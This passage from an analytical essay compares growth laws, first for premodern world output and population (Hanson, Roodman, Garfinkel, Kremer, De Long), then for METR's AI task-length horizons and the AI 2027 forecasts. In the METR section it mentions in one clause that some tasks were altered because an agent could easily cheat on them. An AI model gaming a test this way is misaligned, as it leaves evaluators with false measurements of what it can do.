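Hanson tested both versions by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. The sum of four predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold rise in De Long's figures. The three-mode version, which Hanson prefers, predicted only a 22-fold rise. It has also done worse since 2000. It implies growth of about 5.3% a year around 2010, on its way to 11%, while the sum of four implies 4.5%. World output grew by about 3.6% a year between 2000 and 2019, or 4.3% with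 the allowance for new kinds of goods that De Long builds into his series.

Hanson then asked when a still faster mode might appear. In the three-mode version, each mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next jump is as large as one of the earlier ones, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date is much less certain, with estimates of 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on which earlier mode industry resembles and how one counts the growth within a mode. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within a century. The caution is justified because there are only two jumps between economic modes to learn from, and the third comparison is with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, not growth in output.

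### Revolutions present from the start

Roodman objects that every term in a sum of exponentials is present from the beginning. Taken literally, such a sum implies that the processes behind farming and industry were already at work in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, and took different lengths of time to become large enough to notice.

In Hanson's sum, industry made up a little under half of world output in 1900, or roughly $480 billion in De Long's 1990 dollars. Projected backward at a doubling every 15 years, industrial output falls to one dollar a year around 1320 and a tenth of a cent around 1170. For 10,000 BC, the yearly figure in dollars has more than two hundred zeros after the decimal point. The parts of the sum also grow independently of one another, so it does not account for why industry came after farming.

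Hanson does not rely on the literal reading. He suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy is more likely to discover one. He also looks for small sectors that grew at the new pace before the whole economy did. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. The match with the economy's later pace is suggestive, but one can find some quantity with almost any doubling time.

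If modes arrive when the economy reaches a certain size, the growth rate depends on size, but it rises in steps instead of continuously. Suppose output grows 300-fold during each mode and each new mode is a hundred times faster, which is close to Hanson's summary of the record. The scale exponent B then averages ln 100/ln 300, or about 0.8, over a whole step. If the present mode doubles output every 15 years and lasts for a 300-fold increase, it takes 123 years. The next would take about 15 months and the one after that four or five days. Infinitely many modes would fit into about 125 years, so output would become infinite at a finite date, as it does under a power law. Roodman draws the same conclusion from Hanson's forecast. Hanson considers an endless series quite unreasonable, and output would never become infinite with a finite number of modes, but history can't show how many modes remain.

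### Garfinkel's review of the evidence

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the longest examination of the premodern record. Garfinkel tested what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, which holds that the growth rate of the world economy tended to rise in proportion to its size from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century. He compared it with the view that growth changed once, in the centuries around the industrial revolution.

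A test on the whole record can't distinguish smooth acceleration from a succession of steady rates. If population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown at a steady 2%, a regression of growth on size would still find B well above zero. So Garfinkel looked at the period before the industrial revolution, using Kremer's population figures, which start in 10,000 BC, and fitting the growth rate to population raised to the power B. With data up to 1700, the estimate of B lies between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. As he added later observations, B became distinguishable from zero only around 1750, though the data had already ruled out a B of 1. When he weighted each interval by its length, B was positive for most of the record, but almost entirely because of the single interval between 10,000 and 5000 BC.

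The table uses Kremer's population series as De Long reprints it. The last column changes only the figure for AD 1, from Kremer's 170 million people to the 300 million in the United Nations data.

| Period | Population at the start (millions) | Growth rate a year | Growth rate with 300 million in AD 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 5 | 0.07% | 0.08% |
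| AD 1–1500 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| 1750–1950 | 720 | 0.63% | 0.63% |

Neither column shows any acceleration between 5000 BC and AD 1500. A power law with B at 0.55 would make growth more than three times as fast in the third period as in the second. Treating 10,000 BC to AD 1 as one period gives a growth rate of 0.037% a year, which makes growth over the next fifteen centuries look faster. That acceleration also becomes a slowdown if the population in AD 1 was 50% larger than Kremer's figure. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who mostly disagreed with Garfinkel's review in his comments on it, accepted that the figure could easily be off by that much.

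Garfinkel's other evidence comes from archaeology. Researchers count the charcoal, bones and other remains that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period in a region, assuming that more people leave more remains, and correct for remains lost over time. Most of the published graphs show population surging within a fairly short span, often when intensive farming is thought to have begun there, and then staying flat or declining. Averaged over the few thousand years around a surge, growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500. This is hard to reconcile with a growth rate proportional to population size, since the populations in the surges were much smaller.

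Garfinkel worked from the graphs and summary figures in the published papers and did no statistical fitting of his own. Christiano also objected that the surges come at different times in different regions, and that a size law with enough randomness would also produce surges and stalls. He added that people who change how they live leave different kinds of remains, which could look like a change in their number. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are nearly useless for this question. He also conceded that archaeologists might be dating the start of intensive farming by the very surge it is supposed to explain. He was readier to dismiss estimates from genetics. These measure effective population size, a statistic about genetic diversity, which can fall while the number of people rises, for instance when one tribe wipes out and replaces another.

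He concludes that there is "very little empirical support" for the hypothesis, and that a one-off change in growth is at least as consistent with the evidence. He thinks this gives less reason to expect a future explosion of growth. He also says the data are too poor to establish much about premodern growth rates, and this claim is better supported than the others. A B of 1 does not fit Kremer's own figures, and the evidence for steady growth before 1500 is mostly a failure to detect change in data that could hardly have revealed it.

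### B equal to 1 and B above zero

Roodman's main reply was that the claim Garfinkel tested, that B is 1, was too narrow. Any B above zero gives a blow-up date, so finding that B is below 1 doesn't answer the question in Garfinkel's title. Roodman suggested "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?" as a more accurate title.

Garfinkel agreed. He had begun by investigating whether B was 1, then rewrote parts of the document to ask whether B was above 0, but never finished the change. The radiocarbon graphs were part of the reason, because they offer at least weak evidence for distinguishing B = 0 from B = 1, which predict very different histories, but are too rough to distinguish B = 0 from B = 0.5.

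Roodman is right about the logic, but the distinction doesn't show that growth accelerated before 1700. Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5 is as consistent with zero as with 0.4, and its upper end is just below Roodman's estimates of 0.55 for output and 0.56 for population. Much of the support for those estimates comes from data after 1700.

Roodman also complained that Garfinkel never said what would count against the hypothesis. A claim that growth "tended to be roughly proportional" to size, with no account of the random errors, is compatible with any data. Garfinkel accepted this too, and proposed that if the data from 5000 BC to 1700 were accurate and the model of the errors plausible, the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5. Roodman similarly defended Kremer for checking whether his errors were independent, because a wrong model's errors would not be. The principle is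 sound, but it doesn't help Kremer much, because his errors do come in runs of the same sign.

Garfinkel and Roodman were partly asking different questions. Garfinkel wanted to test Kremer's theory that more people produce faster progress, and only the premodern data matter for that, because every theory accepts that growth rose afterwards. Roodman wanted a forecast, so ignoring the modern data, which are the best available, would have been wasteful. He also found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, since his own equation could not explain the industrial revolution as ordinary noise, but he had no simple equation of state that would produce such episodes. Garfinkel thinks that if growth has jumped twice, the odds of at least one more jump are better than even.

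There is so little evidence from before 1500 that the choice between the two accounts depends heavily on which seems more plausible beforehand. Christiano prefers continuous acceleration with a lot of noise, because it has fewer adjustable constants and because growth clearly accelerated through the centuries after 1500, where the data are best. He adds that the idea of separate eras comes from the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population figures. Garfinkel replies that even the figures for 1500 to 1800 are rough, and that maize and potatoes from the Americas gave the Old World a one-off boost in that period.

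He leans towards a change of regime for historical reasons. Most economic historians describe one. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made little technical progress. Modern countries of similar size can grow at very different rates, as the two Koreas did, so factors other than size can hold growth back. Before coal, almost all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, and this limited how much each person could produce. These facts show that much more than size affects growth, but they are weaker evidence for a single jump. If seven different obstacles mattered, as Christiano points out, one would expect them to disappear at different times and their combined effect to change gradually, unless something tied them together.

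### What the ancient figures rest on

Both sides are fitting curves to unreliable numbers. According to Garfinkel, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC appear to derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. That period covers most of the farming era and includes the interval on which the weighted regression depends.

Most published population series rarely differ by more than about 30%. Roodman warns that this agreement is mostly not independent confirmation, because later authors copied earlier figures, adjusted them or extended them further back. De Long, choosing among the same series, remarks that their closeness doesn't mean they are correct, "just that they are the same". The exception he mentions is one author's estimate for about 5000 BC, which is roughly eight times the others. If there were 40 million people in that year instead of 5 million, growth would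 have been 0.046% a year over the five thousand years before it and 0.029% over the five thousand after, and the jump at the farming revolution in the table above would disappear.

Most authors take their population figures for the period before the Common Era from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). The Yale economist Guinnane argues that results based on it are unreliable. McEvedy and Jones often inferred the size of a population from their view of its economy, which makes their figures a poor measure of economic growth. If a historian assumes that a more advanced economy had more people, a later finding that population and technology rose together may only reflect that assumption.

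Before 10,000 BC the population figures are weaker still. Kremer's go back to estimates that Hanson calls forty-year-old speculations, but Roodman doubts that Hanson's replacements are better. One of them, half a million people in 750,000 BC, comes from multiplying inhabited area by density, but the stated area and density give 9.65 million. Roodman wrote to the paper's author, who was quick to suppose that it contained an error. The other, ten thousand people in two million BC, comes from genetics and covers only the ancestors of people alive today, who may have been a small part of the population at the time. Hanson's hunting mode passes through little more than these two points and the figure for 10,000 BC. If the corrected density calculation were right, population would have more than halved between 750,000 and 10,000 BC, whereas the hunting mode has output growing steadily over that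 period.

Some databases fill the gaps between estimates by interpolation. Suppose a compiler has figures only for AD 1 and 1000, and fills in each century between them at a constant growth rate. A regression then has ten intervals instead of one, so its standard errors shrink without any new evidence, and the series shows a thousand years of steady growth that nobody observed. For this reason Roodman left out the interpolated population figures of a large database built for climate modelling, which he thought could add "spurious information content".

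Output data have a further problem, because almost nobody measured incomes before 1820. De Long noticed that from then until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more income per head. He assumed that the same relation held earlier, when higher incomes would have let more children survive, and used it to calculate incomes before 1820 from population growth. Output is population times income, so a period of fast population growth automatically gets a higher output. Anyone testing whether growth is faster when output is larger will then find a link that his method created. In his series, world output falls by 9% between 1000 and 1300 although population rises by 36%, and the whole fall comes from the formula.

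The formula has less effect over longer periods. Between 10,000 BC and 1500 it raises estimated income by about half, while population rises more than a hundredfold. But it can determine whether growth over a few centuries looks fast or slow. Maddison's later income estimates fall slightly between AD 1 and 1000 and then rise by a quarter by 1500, whereas De Long's rise by about a fifth and then hardly at all. When De Long reprinted his figures in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he called the incomes "largely-Malthusian" and said it was time to update them.

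In his preferred series, De Long multiplies total growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for goods that did not exist then. He calls the factor somewhat arbitrary. Spread over two centuries, it adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800 and nothing before. Growth between 1800 and 1850 is 1.4% a year with the allowance and 0.7% without it. Hanson fitted his modes to the version with the allowance, so part of the jump in growth at the start of industry comes from De Long's assumption. Roodman leaves the adjustment out, pointing out that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also leaves it out when it plots De Long's output figures against their doubling times.

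### What would tell the accounts apart

Better population estimates for the farming era would help most. If growth was steady within the era, its rate should show no trend between about 5000 BC and 1500. If B was near a half, the rate should have risen about ninefold as population grew from 5 million to 425 million. A difference that large would be detectable even in quite noisy estimates, provided they were independent of each other and of any growth model.

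Fitting regions separately would give several tests instead of one, but Roodman judged the existing figures inadequate for this. Eurasia dominates the world total, so a fit to Eurasia alone would hardly differ, and McEvedy and Jones give estimates for only seven dates in the Americas before European contact. Radiocarbon counts are the most promising substitute because they aren't drawn from the same few books. To make them useful, researchers would have to fit both kinds of growth law to them and state a model of the errors, including the chance that a change in the way of life altered what people left behind. Under a step account, a region's growth rate should jump and then stay flat as its population continues to rise. Under a size law, the rate should keep rising, and regions with more people in contact should grow faster.

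Another test is to look for the small, fast-growing parts of the economy that a sum of exponentials requires early on. If industry was a separate growth mode, some region or trade should have been growing at roughly the later world rate well before world output was. Finding one would support Hanson's separate modes even if growth in total world output looked smooth.

One could also compare how well the two accounts forecast. This would mean fitting both to the data available in, say, 1700, 1800 and 1900, using each to assign probabilities to output a century later, and scoring each by the probability it gave to what happened. Hanson's forecast from 1900 and Roodman's refits at successive dates each do part of this, but they use different series and different measures of success, so their results don't show which account forecasts better.

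The slowdown in growth since 1960 is evidence against a power law with fixed constants, and a sum of exponentials would predict roughly this levelling-off. But the slowdown is less decisive than it looks, because Kremer's theory also predicts one once rising incomes reduce fertility.

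## Forecasting from a short series: the length of tasks AI systems can do

Economists may never settle whether the world economy sped up smoothly or in steps, because most of the data they would need were never collected. AI forecasters face a similar choice between growth laws, with a record that begins only in 2019. These laws give similar figures for the next year and very different ones after that.

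The record comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do the tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

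Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, and always failed on another third.

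### The doubling time since March 2025

METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* changed the task set and recalculated the trend. The latest estimate is in METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Estimate | Models released | Tasks | Doubling time |
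|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, old tasks | since 2019 | 170 | 196 days |
| January 2026, old tasks | since 2023 | 170 | 165 days |
| January 2026, new tasks | since 2023 | 228 | 131 days |
| January 2026, old tasks | since 2024 | 170 | 109 days |
| January 2026, new tasks | since 2024 | 228 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | public models | a new, harder set | about 110 days (3.6 months) |

On the old tasks alone, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 as the starting year moves from 2019 to 2024, so growth did speed up. Changing the tasks also made growth look faster. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, in most cases because a description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. On the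 new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new set probably has a slightly different spread of difficulty.

By May 2026 the best models had nearly reached the limit of what that set could measure too, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November set adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

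The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task takes a person twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR's stronger engineers did the harder tasks, which the analysis could not test.

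### Three growth laws for the same record

A shorter doubling time could mean that growth jumped once to a faster constant rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, takes this view. It estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributes the change to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on practice tasks. The post expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing and can't keep expanding so quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

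Growth could instead be speeding up a little every year, as in a time law. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Together with the 110-day doubling time for November 2026, these figures give growth rates of about 10%, 11%, 16% and 19% a month. Because the rates mix different task sets and methods, the apparent steady climb is uncertain.

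The remaining reading is the power law, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. The forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario puts much of its weight on this reading.

In its first paper, METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Those data end before most of the recent speed-up. The result is also only weak evidence against a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, because a hyperbola bends far more sharply than that.

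Comparing the short-run estimates is more informative. According to *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), METR's first report already gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024 onwards, based on only a few data points. The November 2026 figure is 3.6 months. If each doubling since March 2025 had taken 10% less time than the one before, the latest would take well under three months. A single jump in the growth rate in about 2024 fits these two figures better than continuing acceleration, although a trend line averages over a period and so is slow to show a recent change.

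There is also a causal argument for continuing acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic. The investigation found that capabilities there improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's own contribution to research was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace this way requires AI to make researchers about ten times as productive, because their work is only one input alongside computing power and faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

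If better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the growth rate of AI capability depends on its level, as in Kremer's model of population. But ideas get harder to find, so AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, and the feedback could produce a steady growth rate. The pace doubled once in one year, which a one-time jump would also produce. METR also had to withhold most of the evidence it found most informative.

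### One starting point, four forecasts

The next table starts every law at 27 hours in November 2026. The next doubling takes 3.6 months in the middle two rows and the last. Under the two accelerating laws, the doubling after that takes 10% less time. The first row shows what happens if growth slows to its old pace. A work-year is 2,000 hours.

| Growth law | November 2027 | November 2028 | November 2029 |
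|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings return to 7 months | 89 hours | 291 hours | 954 hours |
| Doublings stay at 3.6 months | 272 hours | 2,740 hours (1.4 work-years) | 27,600 hours (14 work-years) |
| Growth rate rises by a fixed amount each month | 373 hours | 12,700 hours (6 work-years) | 1.06 million hours (530 work-years) |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 389 hours | 37,200 hours (19 work-years) | infinite |

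For November 2028, the forecast with shortening doubling times is almost 14 times the forecast with constant doubling times, and 128 times the forecast with a return to the old pace. The forecasts from the two accelerating laws differ by 4% after one year and by a factor of three after two.

Measurements over the next year will probably not show whether the doubling time is constant or shortening, because the two forecasts for November 2027 differ by a factor of 1.4, which is less than the uncertainty in the measurements. METR estimates a horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes, and the intervals for later models are wider.

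Forecasts of the horizon are hard to score for the same reason. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, but the tasks had changed in between, so this doesn't prove that her first forecast was right.

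### The growth assumption in AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of its best engineer 30 times faster and at a thirtieth of the cost. One of their two methods extrapolates METR's horizon at 80% reliability, which was 15 minutes in March 2025, to the length they think a superhuman coder needs. Lifland put that length at ten years and Jurkovic at a month and a half. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Jurkovic gave these 50%, 40% and 10%.

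The assumption about whether doubling times stay constant or shorten matters more the further away the target is. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, Lifland's target of ten-year tasks, counted as 20,000 working hours, takes 73 months to reach if the doubling time is constant and 37 months if it shortens. Jurkovic's target takes 45 months if it is constant and 29 if it shortens. The forecast then brings these dates forward to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

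They gave two main reasons for expecting each doubling to take less time than the last. Recent growth had been faster than the long-run trend, and for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. An AI that had learned to plan over a month might need few new skills to plan over a year.

Titotal answered that a recent speed-up is equally good evidence for a faster exponential. METR had suggested that the gains from the new training might be a one-time boost. On the second reason, titotal calculated that the 10% implies going from one month to two should take about 60% as long as going from one day to two, since there are about five doublings between a day and a month. Titotal saw no evidence for that figure and doubted that the step was easier at all, because language models learn from examples and long projects provide fewer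 of them.

Another argument in the original forecast supported the opposite conclusion. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. But if companies took longer to release the early models, those models' abilities existed earlier than the graph shows, and real progress was slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, but said the criticisms were not strong enough to overturn their core conclusions. Lifland defended publishing a flawed model because readers can then see where an estimate comes from and improve on it. He also conceded that anyone confident that the growth was not superexponential should think superhuman coders by the end of 2027 significantly less likely. This is a large concession, because the data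 they had could not justify confidence either way.

After revisions in May 2025, Lifland's median date from this method moved from 2027 to 2029. In December 2025, AI Futures Project published a new model that puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it predicts less help from AI before that point. The new model still has a setting for how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the horizon becomes. When a reader set it so that the horizon grows exponentially with effective training compute, which combines computing power with better methods, the forecast date for automated coding was as late as 2042. The shape of the curve therefore remained one of the most important assumptions, and it was still based mainly on judgment.

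The record so far doesn't favour either curve. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the superexponential line on the *AI 2027* graph, which stood at four hours for the end of that year. But the stated rules give horizons for August of about 32 minutes with constant doubling times and 33 with shortening ones, and GPT-5 fell short of both. The graph's four hours must include more than the 10% shortening, which alone gives only about an hour by December.

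Since then the 50% horizon has grown from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours, which is 4.75 doublings in about 20 months. These doublings would have taken 21 months at a constant 4.5 months each, or 18 months if the doubling time had been shortening. An error of a factor of two in either horizon would matter more than this three-month difference.

### How a unit can create a hyperbola

A curve can also reach infinity because of the unit in which people measure progress. Suppose that a system gets a share s of the steps in a task right, and that s rises by a fixed amount r every month. Suppose also that we measure the system by 1/(1 − s), the average number of steps it takes to make its first mistake. If s reaches 1 at time T, then 1 − s = r·(T − t), and

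1/(1 − s) = 1/(r·(T − t)).

This is an exact hyperbola, although s rises in a straight line. If one mistake ruins a task, the system completes a task of n steps with probability sⁿ. That probability falls to one half at n = ln 2/(−ln s), or about 0.69/(1 − s), so a 50% horizon counted in steps follows almost the same curve. In the next table, s rises by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Share of steps right | Average steps to first mistake | Longest task completed half the time |
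|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 | 7 steps |
| 5 | 95% | 20 | 14 steps |
| 8 | 98% | 50 | 34 steps |
| 9 | 99% | 100 | 69 steps |
| 10 | 100% | infinite | infinite |

The result depends on the error rate falling by a fixed amount each month until it reaches zero. If the error rate halves every ten months, the horizon doubles every ten months and growth is exponential. If it stops falling at one mistake in 10,000 steps, the horizon levels off at about 6,900 steps. The simple version of the argument is weak because it is hard to see why the error rate should keep falling by the same amount each month all the way to zero.

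A better version of this argument accounts for AIs correcting their own mistakes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that an AI general enough to keep noticing and fixing its errors has no limit on the length of task it can do. Beyond some point, then, each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

A simple model shows how the 50% horizon can become infinite while a system still makes mistakes. Suppose that each attempt either adds one piece to a project, with probability p, or breaks one that the system must then redo. The average progress per attempt is 2p − 1 pieces. If the system may make five attempts for every piece the project needs, it finishes long projects if 2p − 1 is above a fifth, which means p above 60%. Because good and bad luck average out over many attempts, longer projects are more likely to succeed above that threshold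 and less likely to succeed below it. The 50% horizon therefore becomes infinite as p passes 60%, when four attempts in ten still fail. If p rises steadily, the horizon has a blow-up date even though the system's skill doesn't accelerate.

METR's calculation can produce an infinite horizon in the same way. METR models the success rate as a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, and the horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%. If long tasks are hardly harder than short ones, the curve is flatter and crosses 50% at a longer length, and a flat curve above 50% never crosses it. A flatter curve also puts the 50% and 80% horizons further apart. The ratio between them was about 3.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4.6 for OpenAI's o3 and 5.5 for GPT-5, from figures published between March and August 2025. The rise fits the argument, but three ratios with wide errors are weak evidence,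 and METR says that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the unit more directly by reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

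GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two years later, had one of about an hour. Models crossed the flat stretch in between, so the horizon would have grown unusually fast then even if they improved steadily. This may explain some of the apparent acceleration, but the effect would be temporary and wouldn't take the horizon to infinity. For the horizon to become infinite, difficulty would have to level off permanently as tasks get longer. Fithian's line is nearly straight above 30 minutes and shows no sign of this, but the data include too few long tasks to rule it out at lengths of weeks or months.

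The argument from correcting mistakes also works only where a system can tell that it has made one. Newsroom America reports that, on METR's open-ended tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, and the *AI 2027* scenario's were more than 110 times both. The ratios don't refute a hyperbola for benchmark tasks, because the measures differ in more than their growth law, but they suggest that the horizon could become infinite for software tasks with an automatic check while it is still only hours long for ordinary research work.
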